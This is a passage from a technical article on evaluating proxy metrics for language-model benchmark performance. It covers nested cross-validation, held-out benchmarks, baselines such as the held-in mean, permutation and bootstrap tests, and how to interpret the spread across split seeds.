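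The bias also appears on real data with very little tuning. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned two settings of a classifier on 13 datasets. On every dataset, tuning once on all the data gave a lower measured error than tuning inside each fold, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest difference was on a breast cancer dataset. In a separate test on the same data, with the tuning done properly, three classifiers differed by at most 0.22 points, so the choice of test procedure could easily have decided which looked best.

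A biased test also doesn't inflate every method's score equally. Cawley and Talbot studied a common shortcut in which researchers tune on the first five splits of a dataset and use the median settings for all the others. When they applied it to one of three classifiers that had tied under a fair test, that classifier appeared significantly better than the other two. The shortcut raised scores most when the tuning was noisiest. For proxies, this suggests that oracle results will favour the rankers with the largest searches. The three-metric ranker has a larger oracle gap than the single metric, as this would predict, but a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence.

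Nesting corrects the estimate, but the proxy itself can still be a bad choice. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points and tracked its true error at each step. The cross-validation score kept improving, but the true error improved for about 30 to 40 steps and then got worse as the tuning began to fit noise in the sample. They suggest tuning fewer settings, stopping early or averaging several good settings. A team choosing a proxy could start with fewer metrics, or average the ten best instead of using only the top one.

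### When a single level is enough

Wainer and Cawley (2018) later argued against always nesting, in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. They compared nested and single-level cross-validation on 115 datasets. The two procedures picked the same algorithm 71% of the time when choosing among the three strongest, and 62% of the time when choosing among all 12. When they disagreed, the difference in the two choices' accuracy on new data was usually too small to matter in practice. Optimistic estimates don't harm the choice if they are about equally optimistic for every candidate.

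This argument has two conditions. The first is that the candidates need a similar, small amount of tuning, and the algorithms in the study had at most three settings each. Wainer and Cawley cite an earlier comparison between a simple classifier and a version with a separate setting for every input variable. The complex version looked better under single-level cross-validation, but in nested testing it was significantly worse on seven of 13 datasets and better on only one. The rankers that Patel and colleagues compare differ even more in how much they are tuned, since one searches 80 candidates and another millions of combinations.

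The second condition is that the goal is to choose a method for use, not to show that one method is better than another. Gradient boosting ranked first of the 12 algorithms on average under single-level scores, but third under nested scores. It had one more setting to tune than the two algorithms that overtook it. So a team that only wants a proxy can reasonably skip nesting when its candidates are similar. To publish a ρ or claim that its ranker beats a fixed baseline, it needs nesting or fresh data.

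### Benchmarks that developers keep unseen

Some model developers get fresh data by setting aside whole benchmarks until a model is finished. The developers of *Tulu 3* (2024) tuned their post-training recipe on one suite of benchmarks and then checked it on another that covers the same skills. For example, the first suite includes IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, and the second includes IFEval-OOD, a version they wrote with different instructions. They also used the second suite to test versions of the model trained without some of the data, which shows whether each choice helped beyond the benchmarks used to make it.

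| Training data | IFEval (development) | IFEval-OOD (unseen) | MATH (development) | DeepMind Math (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The mathematics data was a good choice, because it added eight points on the development benchmark and nine on the unseen one. The synthetic persona data added nothing on the unseen benchmark, IFEval-OOD, though its 19-point gain on IFEval would have made it look like the better of the two on the development benchmarks alone.

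Even the mathematics results did not transfer perfectly in a later stage of training. As the developers added more preference data, the trends on MATH and DeepMind Math differed enough that they concluded they had overfit to MATH to some extent. They think the main cause was formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models used LaTeX on DeepMind Math too, which often interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracts the answers.

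If some developers have tuned their models heavily on a benchmark, a proxy chosen to match its scores may partly measure which models had that tuning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) recommends that developers declare which benchmarks they used during development and which they held out. OLMo 2's developers held out a suite of benchmarks, but they note that they can't know whether the developers of the models they compare against used those benchmarks during development.

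A reserved benchmark also becomes a less reliable test the more a team uses it to choose between recipes. If the team compares ten equally good recipes on a reserved suite whose average has a standard error of one point, the winner will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Once the team has used the suite to choose a recipe, it needs another suite for the final test.

A reserved benchmark can also become a weaker test through its use in earlier projects. *Olmo 3* (2025) used 43 tasks for development and reserved four more benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Math, LBPP and BBH), on which the developers did not run the model before release. But MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Math were already in Tülu 3's unseen suite, and BBH was one of its development benchmarks. Both projects come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the Olmo 3 team could have known from published results which kinds of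 training data help on those three. This exposure is indirect and much milder than tuning on the benchmarks, but a benchmark that nobody had used would be a stronger test.

The six benchmarks in the study by Patel and colleagues will become less reliable as tests in the same way. Anyone who reads the results and designs an 81st metric to beat 0.81 already knows which kinds of metric work on those benchmarks. Even carefully nested cross-validation on the same matrix can't remove that knowledge. The designer would need to fix every choice first and then run the proxy once on a new benchmark. One benchmark would still leave a lot of uncertainty, because with 18 models a proxy whose true ρ is 0.81 could easily get anything from 0.54 to 0.93. Several new benchmarks would give a more precise answer, especially with new models as well.

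## Checking that the proxy does more than track general ability

A proxy that measured only general ability could pass every test described so far. If the same models do well on every benchmark, the held-out benchmark will rank models much as the others do, and a proxy chosen on the others will transfer to it easily. A leave-tasks-out score is therefore easier to interpret if we know how similarly the benchmarks rank models and how well much simpler measures do on the same test.

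### How similarly benchmarks rank models

BenchPress, a program that fills in missing benchmark scores, relies on benchmarks having a lot in common. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, two numbers per model largely determine its scores on all 133 benchmarks. Public scores cover only 23% of the possible pairings of the 84 models with these benchmarks, so BenchPress's developers measured the overlap on small sets of models and benchmarks with no missing scores. In each set, they looked for the pattern that explains the most variation between models, then for the one that explains the most of the remaining variation.

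| Block | Variation explained by one pattern | By two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 42 models, 4 benchmarks | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 models, 7 benchmarks | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 7 models, 10 benchmarks | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 models, 13 benchmarks | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two patterns explain over 90% of the variation in every block, but small blocks make this easier. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so the best two patterns would explain at least 40% whatever the scores were. In a stronger test, the developers hid scores across the whole matrix and predicted them from the rest. Using two patterns gave the smallest errors.

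The first pattern is close to general ability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, and it ranks the models in nearly the same order as their average scores (ρ = 0.89). The second pattern separates long-context and coding benchmarks from competition mathematics and web search.

The developers then tested BenchPress on 27 newly released models, predicting each model's scores using only models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure understates the error because the developers counted revealed scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are zero by definition, and the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. This problem barely affects the 9.20 figure, which suggests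 that one score is enough to place a new model roughly, but not to separate close rivals.

Zhu found a similar overlap in scores that one company, Artificial Analysis, had measured the same way for every model. Across 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, the average ρ between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) emphasise disagreement instead in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ran 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's τ of only 0.52 between pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, agreed only slightly more, at 0.55.

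These findings are closer than they look, because τ is usually lower than ρ for the same data. If scores are roughly normal, a τ of 0.52 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.71, compared with 0.79 in Zhu's data. A τ of 0.52 also means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. A proxy can therefore order most pairs correctly by tracking general ability, but it needs information about the particular task for the roughly one quarter whose order changes between benchmarks.

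Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how well each model's training prepared it for each test. When Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same practice data for a benchmark before testing it, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Agreement between the benchmarks and perplexity on recent web text and papers rose from 0.48 to 0.74. A measure of general ability may therefore predict quite well how models would do after equal preparation, but the published scores that most proxies have to predict also reflect unequal preparation.

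### A test against a single average

Zhu tested directly whether several numbers per model predict a benchmark better than one average does. The targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or require many steps of tool use. For each target, the test went as follows:

1. Remove the target from the predictors, leaving 11 benchmarks.
2. Split the 96 configurations into five groups and hold one out.
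3. Using the other four groups, put the scores on a common scale and run a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities (factors) that would make the benchmarks rise and fall together.
4. Use the weights from step 3 to compute the factors for the held-out configurations.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the target from the factors, choosing its settings with an inner five-way split, and apply it to the held-out configurations.
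6. Repeat for the other groups.

Refitting the factors for each group matters because a factor analysis of all 96 configurations would let the held-out ones influence the weights used to predict them. Zhu ran the same procedure with simpler and richer sets of predictors and four types of formula. The table gives the best formula for each set, with errors in standard deviations of the target.

| Predictors | Typical error (RMSE) | Variance explained |
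|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

Replacing the average with three factors lowered the squared error by 0.474² - 0.433² = 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. That is about a sixth of the squared error left by the average. The gain was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks. It was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks, at 0.048, so the extra factors aren't specific to economic work.

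The gain depends heavily on the baseline. The paper's methods section names the first factor as the baseline, but its results use a plain average. The gain was 0.037 over the average and would have been about 0.7 over the first factor. The first factor's poor performance is strange, because it is supposed to capture most of what the benchmarks share. One possible reason is that the data determine it only weakly, a problem Zhu mentions when comparing results from different computers.

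The gain from using three factors instead of the average also depends on the type of formula. It was 0.037 with ridge regression and 0.036 with elastic net, which both predict from a weighted sum. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The reason is probably the tree methods rather than the benchmarks, since each forest had only about 77 configurations to learn from. But the result shows that a richer set of predictors can do worse than a single average when there is too little data. The 80-metric rankers in the study by Patel and colleagues learn from far fewer than 77 models.

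Zhu's "leave-one-benchmark-out" test measures transfer to new models, not to new benchmarks, because the formula in step 5 is fitted using the training configurations' scores on the target benchmark.

### Parameter count, release date and the held-in mean

A proxy should beat the easily obtained measures that a team could use instead. The most obvious are a model's parameter count, release date and average score on the held-in tasks.

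Parameter count is easy to look up for open-weight models, but many developers of closed models don't publish it. Release date is nearly always public. In Zhu's data, a curve fitted to release date explains half of the variance in the first factor. Release date would be less useful for the 18 models of Patel and colleagues, because 11 of them were released in two batches, one of Qwen3 models and one of DeepSeek-R1 distillations.

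The held-in mean is likely to be the hardest of the three to beat. Suppose that any two benchmarks have a correlation of $c$ and that their scores are equally spread out. The average of $m$ benchmarks then has a correlation with a new one of

$$\frac{c\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)c}}.$$

With $c$ = 0.79 and 11 benchmarks, the formula gives a correlation of 0.88. Zhu's average of 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, which also corresponds to a correlation of 0.88, so the formula seems accurate enough to use. With four held-in benchmarks, it gives 0.86 if $c$ is 0.79, and 0.80 if $c$ is 0.71, the value implied by Zhang and colleagues' results.

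Patel and colleagues' best rankers reached 0.81 on held-out tasks, also with four held-in benchmarks. The held-in mean would match them if the six benchmarks typically correlated with each other at about 0.72. It is hard to guess whether they do, since these are difficult tests and two are short, but the researchers could calculate the correlations in minutes from their existing score matrix.

Their comparison of the 18 models includes only the two baselines based on loss, not these three. Web loss is a poor substitute for model size because later training can change the loss.

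Even in the invented matrix of five models and three tasks, the held-in mean had a higher average ρ (0.37) than the cross-validated choice between proxies P and Q (0.30).

The held-in mean is often unavailable or uninformative. A newly released model may have no scores, and half-trained or very small models may all score near chance. The mean also takes far longer to compute than a proxy. At the speed that Patel and colleagues report, one run through AIME, HMMT, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA would take about 38 hours per model, compared with minutes for the proxy metrics. A proxy that only tied with the held-in mean would therefore still be useful as a quick measure of general ability, but the result wouldn't support a claim that the proxy detects something about the particular task.

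Another possible baseline is a model's reputation. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, GPT-5.5 guessed hidden scores from five similar models' results. Its median error was 3.50 points with the model and benchmark names and 4.70 without them. BenchPress, which doesn't use names, had an error of 4.63. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the published scores, so this baseline is fair only for models and benchmarks too new to be in its training data.

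### Models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters

The largest of the 18 models has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Almost any sensible measure will put a 70-billion-parameter model above one with 0.6 billion, and every easy pair like this raises ρ. The same proxy could be much worse at comparing models of similar size, which a team with a fixed budget usually has to choose between.

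A partial correlation estimates how large this effect is. It is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what a third predicts about each of them. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the benchmark scores, and suppose for simplicity that size has the same correlation $g$ with both. What remains is

$$\frac{r-g^2}{1-g^2}.$$

For a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.81:

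| Correlation of size with both the proxy and the scores | Correlation left after removing size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 |

The proxy could therefore be excellent or useless for comparing models of the same size, depending on a number that Patel and colleagues don't report. The general form of the calculation, which allows the two correlations with size to differ, also works with the held-in mean in place of size. It then tests whether the proxy predicts if a model will do better or worse on a task than its usual level suggests.

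With so few models, it may be easier to look at a narrow band of sizes. Eight of the 18 models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They come from four base families and make 28 pairs, so ranking them is a reasonable test. A stricter version uses only pairs of models with the same nominal size. The 18 models make 13 of these pairs (six pairs at 8 billion parameters, three at 14 billion, three at 32 billion and one at 3 billion). Parameter count can't order these pairs, so any decision accuracy reliably above 50% must come from something other than parameter count. Each benchmark gives only 13 comparisons, and some share a model, so the team should pool the six benchmarks and still expect a noisy figure.

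Comparing models within a family removes a different shortcut, since a proxy can't rank them by family. But it may still be able to rank them by size, so the best pairs match in both size and base family, as Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B do. Adding more pairs like this would make the test much harder than adding more sizes of Qwen3 would.

As with a capability split, a lower ρ within a size band is hard to interpret without baselines on the same models. If ρ falls from 0.85 across all sizes to 0.5 in the 7-to-14-billion-parameter band for the held-in mean, but only from 0.81 to 0.6 for the proxy, then the proxy adds information beyond the held-in mean that the wide range of sizes had hidden.

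### Shuffling the models

Even a ρ that beats the baselines could partly come from luck in the search. A permutation test measures how high the whole procedure would score if the proxy values had no connection to the benchmark scores:

1. Leave every model's proxy values as they are.
2. Shuffle the rows of the score matrix, so that each model receives another model's scores on all six benchmarks.
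3. Rerun everything on the shuffled data, including the choice of metrics, the fitting of the ranker and any tuning, in every fold and for every draw of models.
4. Record the final average ρ.
5. Repeat with 999 different shuffles. If $b$ of them score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$.

The shuffle should move whole rows, because shuffling each benchmark separately would destroy the correlation between benchmarks, which is the main reason a proxy can pass by luck. The models used to choose the proxy are also in the final ranking, so the shuffled results may average well above zero. The real ρ should therefore be compared with those results instead of with zero.

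Shuffling only after choosing the proxy would miss all of this, because it would treat the winner of a long search as if it were the only candidate. The full test takes 300,000 selections for each ranker in the study by Patel and colleagues (300 for each of 999 shuffles and the real data), but no new runs of any language model. The search for the three-metric ranker is slow, so a team could use fewer draws of models for it, as long as it does the same with the real data.

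The test should also use the same summary statistic as the published result. Patel and colleagues average the absolute value of ρ, which has a chance level of 0.19 with 18 models but about 0.3 with the eight models in the 7-to-14-billion-parameter band, so it is better to average the signed values.

Passing this test shows only that the proxy is related to the scores, and a proxy that tracked only model size would pass easily. To test for more than size, the team can shuffle only among models of similar size. Of the 18 models, five have fewer than 5 billion parameters, five have 7 or 8 billion, three have 14 billion and five have 30 billion or more. Shuffling within these groups allows more than ten million arrangements, each of which preserves most of the relationship between size and score. A proxy that does better than nearly all of these arrangements must be picking up differences between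 models of similar size. These could still be differences in general ability, for example because one developer's training recipe is better overall.

### Swapping in another task's proxy values

Patel and colleagues compute their metrics from each benchmark's own solutions, and they think this link to the task is why the metrics forecast accuracy better than web loss does. One way to test this explanation is to rank the models on one benchmark using proxy values from another.

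In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found high correlations between almost all the benchmark scores. Some of this correlation came from question format, such as multiple choice or true/false, rather than the skills being tested. A proxy could therefore transfer between two benchmarks because they share a format.

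For each benchmark, Wu and colleagues searched about 8.45 billion tokens of ordinary text for a small set whose perplexity predicts the models' scores, which they call the benchmark's signature. With so many candidates, the best token would reach a correlation of about 0.86 with any ranking of 32 models by chance, if the tokens were independent. One could test whether the signatures are specific to their benchmarks by using a coding benchmark's signature to predict scores on a history benchmark, and the reverse. If the swapped signatures predicted new models' scores as well as the original ones did, they would mostly be measuring what the two benchmarks share.

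Leave-two-tasks-out makes the swap easy, because each fold has two benchmarks that played no part in choosing the proxy. In the fold that holds out GPQA and USACO, the researchers would choose a metric on the other four benchmarks. They would then compute it on the USACO solutions, use those values to predict how the models rank on GPQA, and repeat the test with the two benchmarks reversed. The 15 folds cover all 30 ways of predicting one benchmark from another's solutions. The researchers would compare each resulting ρ with the ρ that the same metric gets from the predicted benchmark's own solutions in the same fold.

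Related benchmarks should be analyzed separately, because a swap between them reveals little about general ability. HMMT solutions ought to rank models well on AIME even if the metric is highly specific to mathematics. Swaps between science questions and programming contests are more informative. If ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when programming solutions replace science ones, the solutions carry information about the task, and a team with a new benchmark should pay experts to write some. If ρ stays at 0.8, the team could avoid that expense and use one standard set of solutions to rank its models on every benchmark.

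## What the spread across split seeds measures

Patel and colleagues report their best result as 0.81 ± 0.04. The ± measures how much the average changes when the researchers use a different 11 of the same 18 models to choose the proxy. It doesn't mean that the ranker would score between 0.77 and 0.85 on other models and benchmarks, although a reader could easily take it that way.

### Where the 0.04 comes from

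Every seed covers all 15 pairs of held-out benchmarks and ranks all 18 models, so the seeds differ only in which models are used for selection. The 0.04 is the standard deviation over 20 seeds. For the same ranker, the standard deviation is larger on single benchmarks, from 0.05 on SuperGPQA to 0.11 on AIME.

The draws also overlap. Two random draws of $m$ models from 18 have $m^2/18$ models in common on average, which is 6.7 for draws of 11. Patel and colleagues found that the spread shrinks as the draws get larger:

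| Share of models drawn | Models | Possible draws | Average overlap | Reported spread | Spread corrected for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 4 | 3,060 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 11 | 31,824 | 6.7 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 16 | 153 | 14.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 18 | 1 | 18 | must be 0 | can't be estimated |

The last column divides the reported spread by $\sqrt{1-m/18}$, the usual correction for sampling without replacement from a small population. The correction is exact only for a simple average, so these values are rough estimates of how much the result would vary if every seed could choose the proxy on fresh models. Some of the fall in spread is real, because a ranker that learns from more scores depends less on any one of them. But if every seed drew all 18 models, the draws would be identical and the spread would be zero, however unreliable the result was. A team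 could therefore make its ± as small as it liked by drawing more of its models for each seed.

The ± still measures how stable the choice is. The single-metric proxy has a ρ of 0.64 ± 0.17 on SuperGPQA, so its success there depends heavily on which 11 models are used. The ± doesn't predict what would happen with new models or new tasks, because the test includes neither.

### Why more seeds don't shrink the real uncertainty

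Researchers often divide a standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs to get a standard error. Here that gives 0.04/√20, or about 0.009, and a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.83. With 2,000 seeds, the standard error would be 0.0009. This standard error only describes how close the average over the sampled splits is to the average over all 31,824. As an estimate of the uncertainty about new models, it is even further off than the 0.04.

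O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling variance comes from the data the researchers happened to collect, and split noise comes from how they happened to divide it. For an average over $J$ independent repetitions,

$$\text{total variance} = \text{sampling variance} + \frac{\text{split noise}}{J}.$$

They prove this for repeated K-fold cross-validation, and the same arithmetic applies to random draws of models because the seeds are independent once the score matrix is fixed. Suppose sampling variance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.08 and split noise alone gives 0.04. The total is 0.089 with one seed and 0.080 with twenty. More seeds cannot bring it below 0.08, because averaging over seeds reduces only the split noise.

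### An interval for ρ with 18 models

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that the errors look roughly normal. For a correlation $r$ from $n$ models, compute

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm 1.96\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

and convert both ends back with the hyperbolic tangent. The constant $c$ is 1 for an ordinary Pearson correlation. With $r$ = 0.81 and $n$ = 18, $z$ is 1.127 and the margin is 0.506, which gives an interval from 0.55 to 0.93 on a single task.

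Rank correlations need a slightly wider interval. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives $c=\sqrt{1+r^2/2}$ for Spearman correlations, which widens the interval to between 0.50 and 0.94. Even this is too narrow, because the formula assumes normally distributed scores and independent models, and nine of the 18 models share a base family. If the 18 were only as informative as ten independent models, the interval would run from 0.27 to 0.96. The formula also treats the proxy as fixed, although the researchers chose it again in every fold.

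### Averaging six tasks scored on the same models

The 0.81 is an average over six benchmarks, which ought to be more precise than a result from one. If the errors on the six were independent, averaging would shrink the margin by a factor of √6. But all six results use the same 18 models, so a lucky set of models can raise several of them at once. If the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of $q$, the margin shrinks only to $\sqrt{(1+5q)/6}$ of its original size. Starting from the interval of 0.55 to 0.93:

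| Correlation between errors on two tasks | Approximate 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.93 |

A value of about 0.5 is plausible. A standard formula for correlations that share a variable gives roughly this value when a proxy correlates at 0.81 with each of two benchmarks and the benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.79, the average Zhu found.

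Much of the difference between benchmarks could also be due to chance. The linear ranker's results on the six benchmarks have a standard deviation of 0.07. With $q$ = 0.5, chance variation from having only 18 models would produce a standard deviation of about 0.06 even if the proxy worked equally well on every benchmark. So the gap between AIME at 0.73 and MMLU-Pro at 0.88 may have very little to do with mathematics. The interval of 0.73 to 0.89 for benchmarks in general was calculated from the spread among these six results, so it leaves out the errors that all six share.

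### Resampling models, tasks or both

Bootstrapping doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. It imitates collecting new data by repeatedly resampling the existing data with replacement, then measures how much the recomputed result varies. With a score matrix, the analyst has to choose whether to resample rows, columns or both.

Deutsch and colleagues compared these options for metrics such as ROUGE, which score machine-written summaries as a cheap substitute for human judges. One of their measures has the same form as the average ρ here. For each document, it correlates the metric with the human scores across summarization systems, then it averages these correlations over documents. They split the systems and documents in half at random, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other. The table shows how often it did in 1,000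 repetitions for the metric QAEval.

| What they resampled | TAC'08 (58 systems) | CNN/DM, Fabbri annotations (16 systems) | CNN/DM, Bhandari annotations (25 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| Documents | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| Both | 92% | 93% | 88% |

They treat 95% as the ideal, which is too strict because the other half's correlation has its own random error. A perfectly calibrated 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. By the 83% standard, resampling in one direction gives intervals that are too narrow, and resampling in both gives intervals that are slightly too wide, which is the safer mistake.

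The resulting intervals can be very wide. On the set with 16 systems, close to the 18 models here, the interval for ROUGE-2's Kendall's τ ran from -0.09 to 0.84 when each system's scores were averaged before correlating. ROUGE-2 could therefore misrank anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of the pairs of systems. A follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), narrowed such intervals by computing the automatic metric on the whole test set, not just the documents people had judged. A team could compute its proxy on more solutions, but this reduces only the noise in the proxy and doesn't add any models.

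Drawing individual cells of the matrix would be a bad mistake, because it treats them as independent and misses most of the variation that comes from whole rows and columns. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, describes each cell as the sum of an overall average, a row effect, a column effect and a residual. The pigeonhole bootstrap draws rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they meet. If the row effects, column effects and residuals have equal variance, Owen's formulas imply that drawing cells from a complete 18-by-6 table gives about a third of the true standard deviation of the table's average.

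Owen found that the pigeonhole bootstrap slightly overestimates the variance in large tables, but not necessarily in tables with six columns. In the same 18-by-6 example, its estimate is about 4% too small, because a sample of six tasks understates how much tasks vary. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for this kind of data. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the method to three or more crossed factors, so a team with many expert solution-writers could resample the writers too.

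For the study of 18 models, the procedure could go like this:

1. Save the proxy score that each fitted ranker gives every model on its held-out tasks.
2. Draw 18 models with replacement, and use the same draw for every task.
3. Draw six tasks with replacement, or whole blocks of related tasks.
4. Recompute ρ for these models on these tasks with every saved ranker, and average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

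The procedure omits step 3 for a claim about new models on the same six benchmarks, and step 2 for a claim about new benchmarks and the same 18 models. It needs no new language model runs.

This resampling keeps the saved rankers fixed, so it omits the variation from choosing a proxy on different data. Rerunning the selection in each resample would include that variation, but a resample of six tasks contains only four different ones on average, and one copy of a task could be held in while another is held out. The team would have to keep all copies of a task or model on the same side of the split, and would often have only two different tasks left for choosing the proxy.

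### Correcting for overlapping splits

A cheaper remedy is to adjust the spread across seeds for the overlap between them. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, estimate the variance of an average over $J$ random splits as

$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of data points used for training, $n_2$ is the number used for testing, and $S^2$ is the variance of the $J$ results. The familiar standard error keeps only the $1/J$.

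The extra term makes up for variation that doesn't appear in the spread across seeds. Suppose each result has variance $v$ and any two results have correlation $r$. The average of $J$ results then has variance $v\,(r+(1-r)/J)$, but $S^2$ is around $v(1-r)$, because variation that the results share doesn't spread them apart. Dividing the first by the second gives $1/J + r/(1-r)$. Nadeau and Bengio couldn't estimate $r$ well from one dataset, so they set it to the share of the data in the test set, which turns $r/(1-r)$ into $n_2/n_1$.

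Suppose a team chooses its proxy on 11 models, tests it only on the other seven, and repeats this with 20 seeds. If the standard deviation of the 20 results is 0.15, the ordinary standard error is 0.034 and the corrected one is 0.124. The correction can't fix the published 0.04, because every seed behind that figure tests on the same 18 models. The spread therefore contains almost none of the variation that comes from the choice of test models, and multiplying it by a constant can't add that variation. The correction also accounts for only one dimension of the matrix at a time.

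In simulations, Nadeau and Bengio found that the uncorrected test rejected true hypotheses far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected test was about right or slightly cautious. O'Connell and Speiser later showed that, for large samples, the correction is accurate if researchers fit the model by minimising the same loss they report, but otherwise it can err in either direction. RankSVM minimises a penalty on pairs, while the reported measure is ρ, so the correction is only a rough guide for these rankers.

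### What the theory rules out

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every kind of data. One dataset gives one set of fold results, and if they were all too high together, their spread would not show it. An earlier conference version of the paper warns that simple estimators "may grossly underestimate variance".

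Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated datasets with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. The usual 90% intervals from cross-validation missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. To correct this, they use a form of nested cross-validation to estimate the variance, not to make choices such as the number of tokens.

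They also proved that, for least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validated score is statistically independent, given the features, of the true error of the model fitted to that dataset. The score depends only on the residuals, which carry no information about how good the fitted coefficients are. It is a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to other datasets of the same kind. The proof doesn't cover RankSVM, but it is a good reason not to assume that a high leave-tasks-out score means a team's particular proxy is better than the same method would usually produce.

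### How many seeds to run

A team needs enough seeds to make split noise small next to the uncertainty from having few models and tasks. If the standard deviation across seeds is $s$, averaging about $(s/0.01)^2$ seeds brings the standard error down to 0.01. That takes 16 seeds for draws of 60% and 100 for draws of 20%, so the 20 seeds in the study were enough for its main result. Nadeau and Bengio likewise found that using more than 15 splits did little to help their tests detect real differences.

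It also helps to leave out each model equally often. With 20 random draws of 11 models from 18, each model is left out about eight times on average, but one may be left out four times and another twelve. O'Connell and Speiser show that this imbalance adds variance, and that K-fold designs avoid most of it because they hold out every data point equally often. A team could split the 18 models at random into three groups of six, leave out each group once, and do this for seven different groupings. This gives 21 selections, with each model left out of exactly seven.

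The team should fix the seeds before looking at any results. If each seed's result has a standard deviation of 0.04 around 0.81, the best of 20 seeds would be about 0.88, and reporting only that seed would make the ranker seem much better than it is. Averaging over 20 seeds leaves much less to gain from such selection, since even the best of ten such averages would be only about 0.01 higher. The team should also fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until one method scores higher is another way to cheat.

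### Comparing two proxies on the same draws

Two proxies can have widely overlapping intervals even when one is consistently better, because a hard task or an odd set of models lowers the scores of both. The comparison should therefore use the same folds and the same draws for both proxies, and look at the difference within each. The published averages allow a simple version by task:

| Held-out task | Three metrics | Linear RankSVM | Difference |
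|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.74 | 0.73 | -0.01 |
| GPQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| HMMT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| USACO | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

The average difference is 0.03. The standard error of the six differences is 0.011, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.005 to 0.06. So the linear ranker probably has a small advantage for these 18 models on benchmarks like these. Treating the two columns as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.042 and make the difference look like noise. Neither calculation shows whether the advantage would hold for other models.

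To compare two proxies, the team can compute both proxies' ρ on each bootstrap resample of models and take the difference. To compare them across seeds, it can put the variance of the differences into Nadeau and Bengio's formula, as long as each seed tests only on unseen models. Nadeau and Bengio designed the formula for comparing two algorithms as well as for testing one.

A permutation test is another option. It asks how large a difference would appear if the two proxies were interchangeable:

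1. Rank the models by each proxy within each task.
2. For each model, toss a coin. On heads, swap its two ranks on every task.
3. Recompute the difference in average ρ.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

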